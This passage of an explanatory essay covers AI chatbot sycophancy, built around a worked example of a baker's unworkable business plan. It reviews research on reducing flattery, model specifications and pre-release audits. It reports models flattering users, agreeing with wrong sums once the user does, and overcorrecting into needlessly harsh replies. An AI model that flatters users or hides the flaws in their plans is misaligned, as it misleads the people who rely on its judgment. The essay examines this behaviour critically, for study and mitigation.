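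The change would be broader if it also affected how she discusses money with her husband or takes advice at work. Habits sometimes carry over, as when people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. But her humility could weaken without the change spreading that far. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that real people, who are never fully consistent, can be humble and arrogant at the same time, so she might become arrogant only about her prose.

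On Roberts and Wood's account, she has become less humble if she used to write for hours thinking only about her characters and now stops after every paragraph to find out what the chatbot thinks. This would apply even if she takes the agent's criticism well.

Asking a writer whether a chatbot's praise has made her less humble won't settle the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, "I'm modest" is an odd thing for a modest person to say, and arrogant people may not notice their arrogance. Haggard and colleagues' questionnaire predicted open-mindedness even after they controlled for people's wish to look good, but it still relies on self-description. Researchers could also question the writer's friends or watch how she responds to sound criticism. To find out whether the chatbot was responsible, they would need to randomly assign many writers to a model that gives admiring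 feedback or one that gives candid feedback for a year, then test them some months after they stop using it.

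## Ways to reduce AI flattery while keeping encouragement

A chatbot can acknowledge how someone feels, praise something they did well and still disagree with them in a single reply. But developers who remove uncritical agreement may also lose the warmth and encouragement people want, because warmth and agreement tend to occur together. Training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic, and readers often mistake agreement for empathy.

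Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is excited about opening a bakery. She has baked for friends for ten years and is sure the business will work, so she plans to leave her job in March. Each loaf costs her £2.50 to make and will sell for £4. The shop's rent is £3,000 a month, and her oven can bake 40 loaves a day, six days a week. To pay the rent alone, she would have to sell

£3,000 ÷ £1.50 = 2,000 loaves a month,

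but the oven can bake only about 1,000.

A flattering reply might be: "What an inspiring plan! Ten years of baking for people you love has given you a gift most business owners never have. Leaving your job takes real courage, and customers will taste that passion in every loaf. You may want a catchier name for the shop."

A better reply might be: "It makes sense that you're excited after ten years of baking for friends. You've also worked out what each loaf costs, which lets us check the plan. I don't think it works yet, because you'd need to sell 2,000 loaves a month to cover the rent and your oven can bake about 1,000. I'd keep the job for now. A weekend market stall would show you how many people will pay £4."

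The better reply is at least as warm as the flattering one. Its praise is warranted because she worked out her costs, and someone who hadn't would not receive it. It also praises something she did rather than her talent, though the evidence that this kind of praise works better is weak. The flattering reply criticizes only the shop's name, much as Plutarch's flatterer complains about the paper when the writing is terrible.

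### Turning statements into questions

One way to reduce flattery is to change the user's message before the model answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" They had a model turn each question into ten statements, some plain and others beginning with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two AI judges scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

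Models' answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while their answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the full scale. The median score was only 1, so a minority of very agreeable answers probably account for much of the gap. Models were most sycophantic when the user sounded most certain.

The researchers then tested three approaches on the statements. The first told the model to answer without being sycophantic. The second told it to restate the message as a question and then answer the question. In the third, a separate model wrote the question and passed it to the first model to answer.

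The published estimates are in log odds, so they can be converted into changes in the odds that an answer scores above any given point on the scale. The estimate was 1.13 without any of these changes and −0.55 when a separate model wrote the question, and

e^(−0.55 − 1.13) ≈ 0.19,

which means the odds fell by 81%.

| Change | Fall in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
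| Having the model restate the message as a question | 62% |
| Having a separate model write the question | 81% |

Having a separate model reword the message may work best because the answering model never receives the signs of how committed the user is. But it also loses details that an encouraging reply needs. If the baker's message becomes "Will this bakery cover its rent?", the question omits that she is excited and has baked for ten years. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewording could reduce empathy or subtly change what the user meant, and they suggest exceptions where people want reassurance.

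The experiment's questions had no right answers, so it shows that models agreed less but not whether they gave better advice. It also used single messages written by a model. In a real conversation, the baker could restate her certainty in every message.

### Changing what a model assumes about the user

Flattery may also come from a wrong guess about what the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked AI models to describe the people behind various prompts. For questions about personal matters, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of the descriptions. (The researchers use "assumptions" as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs.)

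It might seem that a model would flatter less if it had to state its assumptions before replying. In fact, this could make its replies more sycophantic. The researchers reduced sycophancy by changing the model's internal activity instead:

1. They had a model score nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1, including that the user wants validation, wants information or is right.
2. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts one of these scores from a model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. Each probe gives a direction in which to change the activity so that the predicted score rises.
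3. While the model wrote its reply, they shifted its activity along that direction:

h_steered = h + αv.

Here h is the original activity, v is the direction and α is the strength of the shift. A negative α weakens the assumption.

Weakening the assumption that the user wants validation made replies less validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants information or practical help also made models slightly less likely to accept a doubtful premise. The small size of that second effect is a serious limit for someone like the baker, because a model might stop calling her courageous but still explain how to open in March without mentioning that the plan can't pay the rent.

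The method caused a fairly small drop in quality. Replies lost at most about 10% of their score from a reward model, compared with more than 50% when the researchers used probes trained on sycophancy itself. However, reward models may score flattering replies higher, so some of the drop could reflect less flattery rather than worse replies. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers have but users of ChatGPT don't.

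Cheng and colleagues think models overestimate how much users need comfort because they learn from conversations between people. In one set of questions worded to hint at a wish for reassurance, participants said the asker wanted emotional support or validation 94% of the time when the question was for a person. When they imagined asking an AI, they expected such support 58% of the time. For posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the figures were 68% and 54%.

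The instructions may explain part of this difference, because one group judged what somebody else was seeking and the other imagined asking the question themselves. Even so, in more than half of the answers about AI, participants chose support over information. Assuming that people always want only facts would be wrong about as often as assuming that they always want comfort.

The link between assumptions about users and flattery also varies between models. Cheng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between assuming that a user wants emotional support and giving a validating reply. *Social Priors* (2026) applied their method to a different model and found a correlation of 0.31. In a version of that model altered with antisocial descriptions of AI users, the correlation disappeared.

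### Editing replies and retraining models

A developer can also edit a reply after the model has written it. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral AI this way, using a second pass to remove validating language. A second pass is easy to add to an existing chatbot but requires more computation. The experiments compared the edited replies with deliberately sycophantic ones, so they don't show how much flattery the second pass removed from the drafts.

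Removing praise from a reply doesn't add the criticism it lacks. If an editor cut "What an inspiring plan!" from the flattering reply, the baker still wouldn't learn that her oven is too small, and she would lose praise she deserved. A second pass that checked the plan's numbers would probably help more than one that removed compliments.

Retraining a model could reduce flattery without adding a step to every conversation. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports an early success with questions of fact. Google's PaLM models would agree with obviously wrong sums if the user did, even when they could identify the sums as wrong if the user gave no opinion. Further training on simple artificial examples made them less likely to follow the user's opinion. The training worked best when the researchers first removed examples with claims the model couldn't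 already judge correctly.

That condition is hard to meet in personal advice. A model can check whether a sum is wrong, but not whether a woman was right to shout at her sister. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier methods of reducing sycophancy, including those aimed at factual questions, have had limited effect on social sycophancy. Business plans may be a good place to start, because they involve both feelings and claims that a model can check.

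### What users can do

Users can apply the findings on questions themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, which summarizes Dubois and colleagues' study for general readers, recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of saying "I believe X is true". The wording of the question still matters, since "It'll work, right?" makes the hoped-for answer obvious. The baker would do better to ask how many loaves she must sell to cover the rent, because she can check the answer.

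Asking for criticism also helps, but a model told to find faults may find them in any plan. If it criticises good and bad plans equally, its criticism is as uninformative as praise for everything. A user can test for this by submitting a plan they know is good and checking whether the model describes it that way.

Users can also hide whose work it is, for instance by asking the model to choose between two plans without saying which is their own. ELEPHANT gives some reason to expect this to work, since several models told whichever side of a quarrel was asking that they weren't at fault. Dubois and colleagues tried a similar change, replacing "I believe" with "the user believes", but it lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score by only about 21%. This hid little, because "the user" is still the person receiving the answer. Users will find it harder to hide their side in a quarrel, because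 a man who retells the argument from his brother's side may still leave out what his brother would have said.

All of these techniques work only if the user suspects flattery and wants to avoid it. Warning labels might prompt that suspicion, but in tests they did not reliably reduce a sycophantic AI's influence. Letting users choose the AI's personality doesn't solve the problem either, since most people chose the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that measures aimed at users are unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models. They leave open whether reflective prompts or warnings about long-term effects could change what users prefer.

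### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reports that an early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec said its models should act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Despite this rule, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update within months and had to withdraw it for excessive flattery.

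OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that hides the flaw in the baker's plan does not support her agency, even if it does exactly what she asked.

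OpenAI's updated Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns against one that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model should mention consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision.

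Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks many of the new examples are too easy to show what the model should do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI downplayed kindness and love of humanity while cutting what it called style guidance, and argues that both are more than style. Without kindness, a model can give worse advice. The baker's excitement is part of her situation, and a reply that ignored it might be accurate and still fail to persuade her to keep her job.

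Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection. It should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue more. Both documents seem to call for much the same reply to the bakery plan.

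In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec in 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures are weak evidence about flattery, because the test covered 225 requirements, with fewer than three conversations per requirement on average. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the judge. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

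The test dates from March 2026, so it doesn't cover the new Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Anthropic's simulated sessions measure Claude's sycophancy more directly, but the company runs and grades them itself.

### Testing models before release

Companies may be slow to reduce flattery on their own because users tend to prefer it. Cheng and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint on the conflict experiments that any remedy must address this incentive. One proposal is a behavioural audit, in which outside testers measure how a model treats users before the company releases it.

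In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and to let independent auditors publish their findings. The letter isn't legally binding. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers matters such as suicidal users and telling people that they are talking to an AI, but doesn't limit flattery.

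A legal limit would need a definition of flattery that an auditor could apply. Counting compliments wouldn't be enough, because a company could pass by making its model harsh. Anthropic's newer models have already become slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies as their sycophancy has fallen. An audit could avoid rewarding harshness by using equal numbers of sound and unsound plans and comparing how often the model approves of each. For example:

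| Invented model | Approves of sound plans | Approves of unsound plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Harsh | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Discerning | 85% | 15% | 70 points |

The flattering and harsh models are equally bad at telling people whether their plan is sound, but a test that counted only approval of unsound plans would rank the harsh model first. Auditors would have to score warmth separately, since the discerning model could still be needlessly rude.

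Wording also matters in an audit. *SyPS* (2026) gives models the same situation in several forms, including one where the user pleads to be told they are not to blame. Testing only neutral wording could make a model look more honest than it is with anxious or insistent users. Ibrahim and colleagues add that tests of a single reply can't assess effects that build up over weeks. A long audit would be more informative, but companies now replace their models so often that the model might be out of use before the audit finished.

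### Respecting users who want praise

Some users understand the risks of what they are asking for. If the baker says that she has seen the numbers, accepts the risk and wants help choosing tiles, repeating the objection in every reply would be paternalistic. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as saying that the model should warn people about a mistake but let them make it. The model can help her choose tiles without pretending that the rent problem is solved.

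The same applies to someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview, since they won't mistake it for an assessment. A permanent setting is riskier, because someone who switches on "always be supportive" in January may show the chatbot a business plan in June and mistake its enthusiasm for a judgment of the plan. The chatbot could keep its supportive tone and still point out that the plan can't cover the rent.

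Cheng, Sieh and colleagues suggest showing users what the model assumes about them and letting them correct it. The baker might see the chatbot's assumption that she wanted reassurance and change it to say she wanted an honest assessment. The researchers have not tested how people would respond, and some might choose reassurance every time, though they would at least know they had asked for it.
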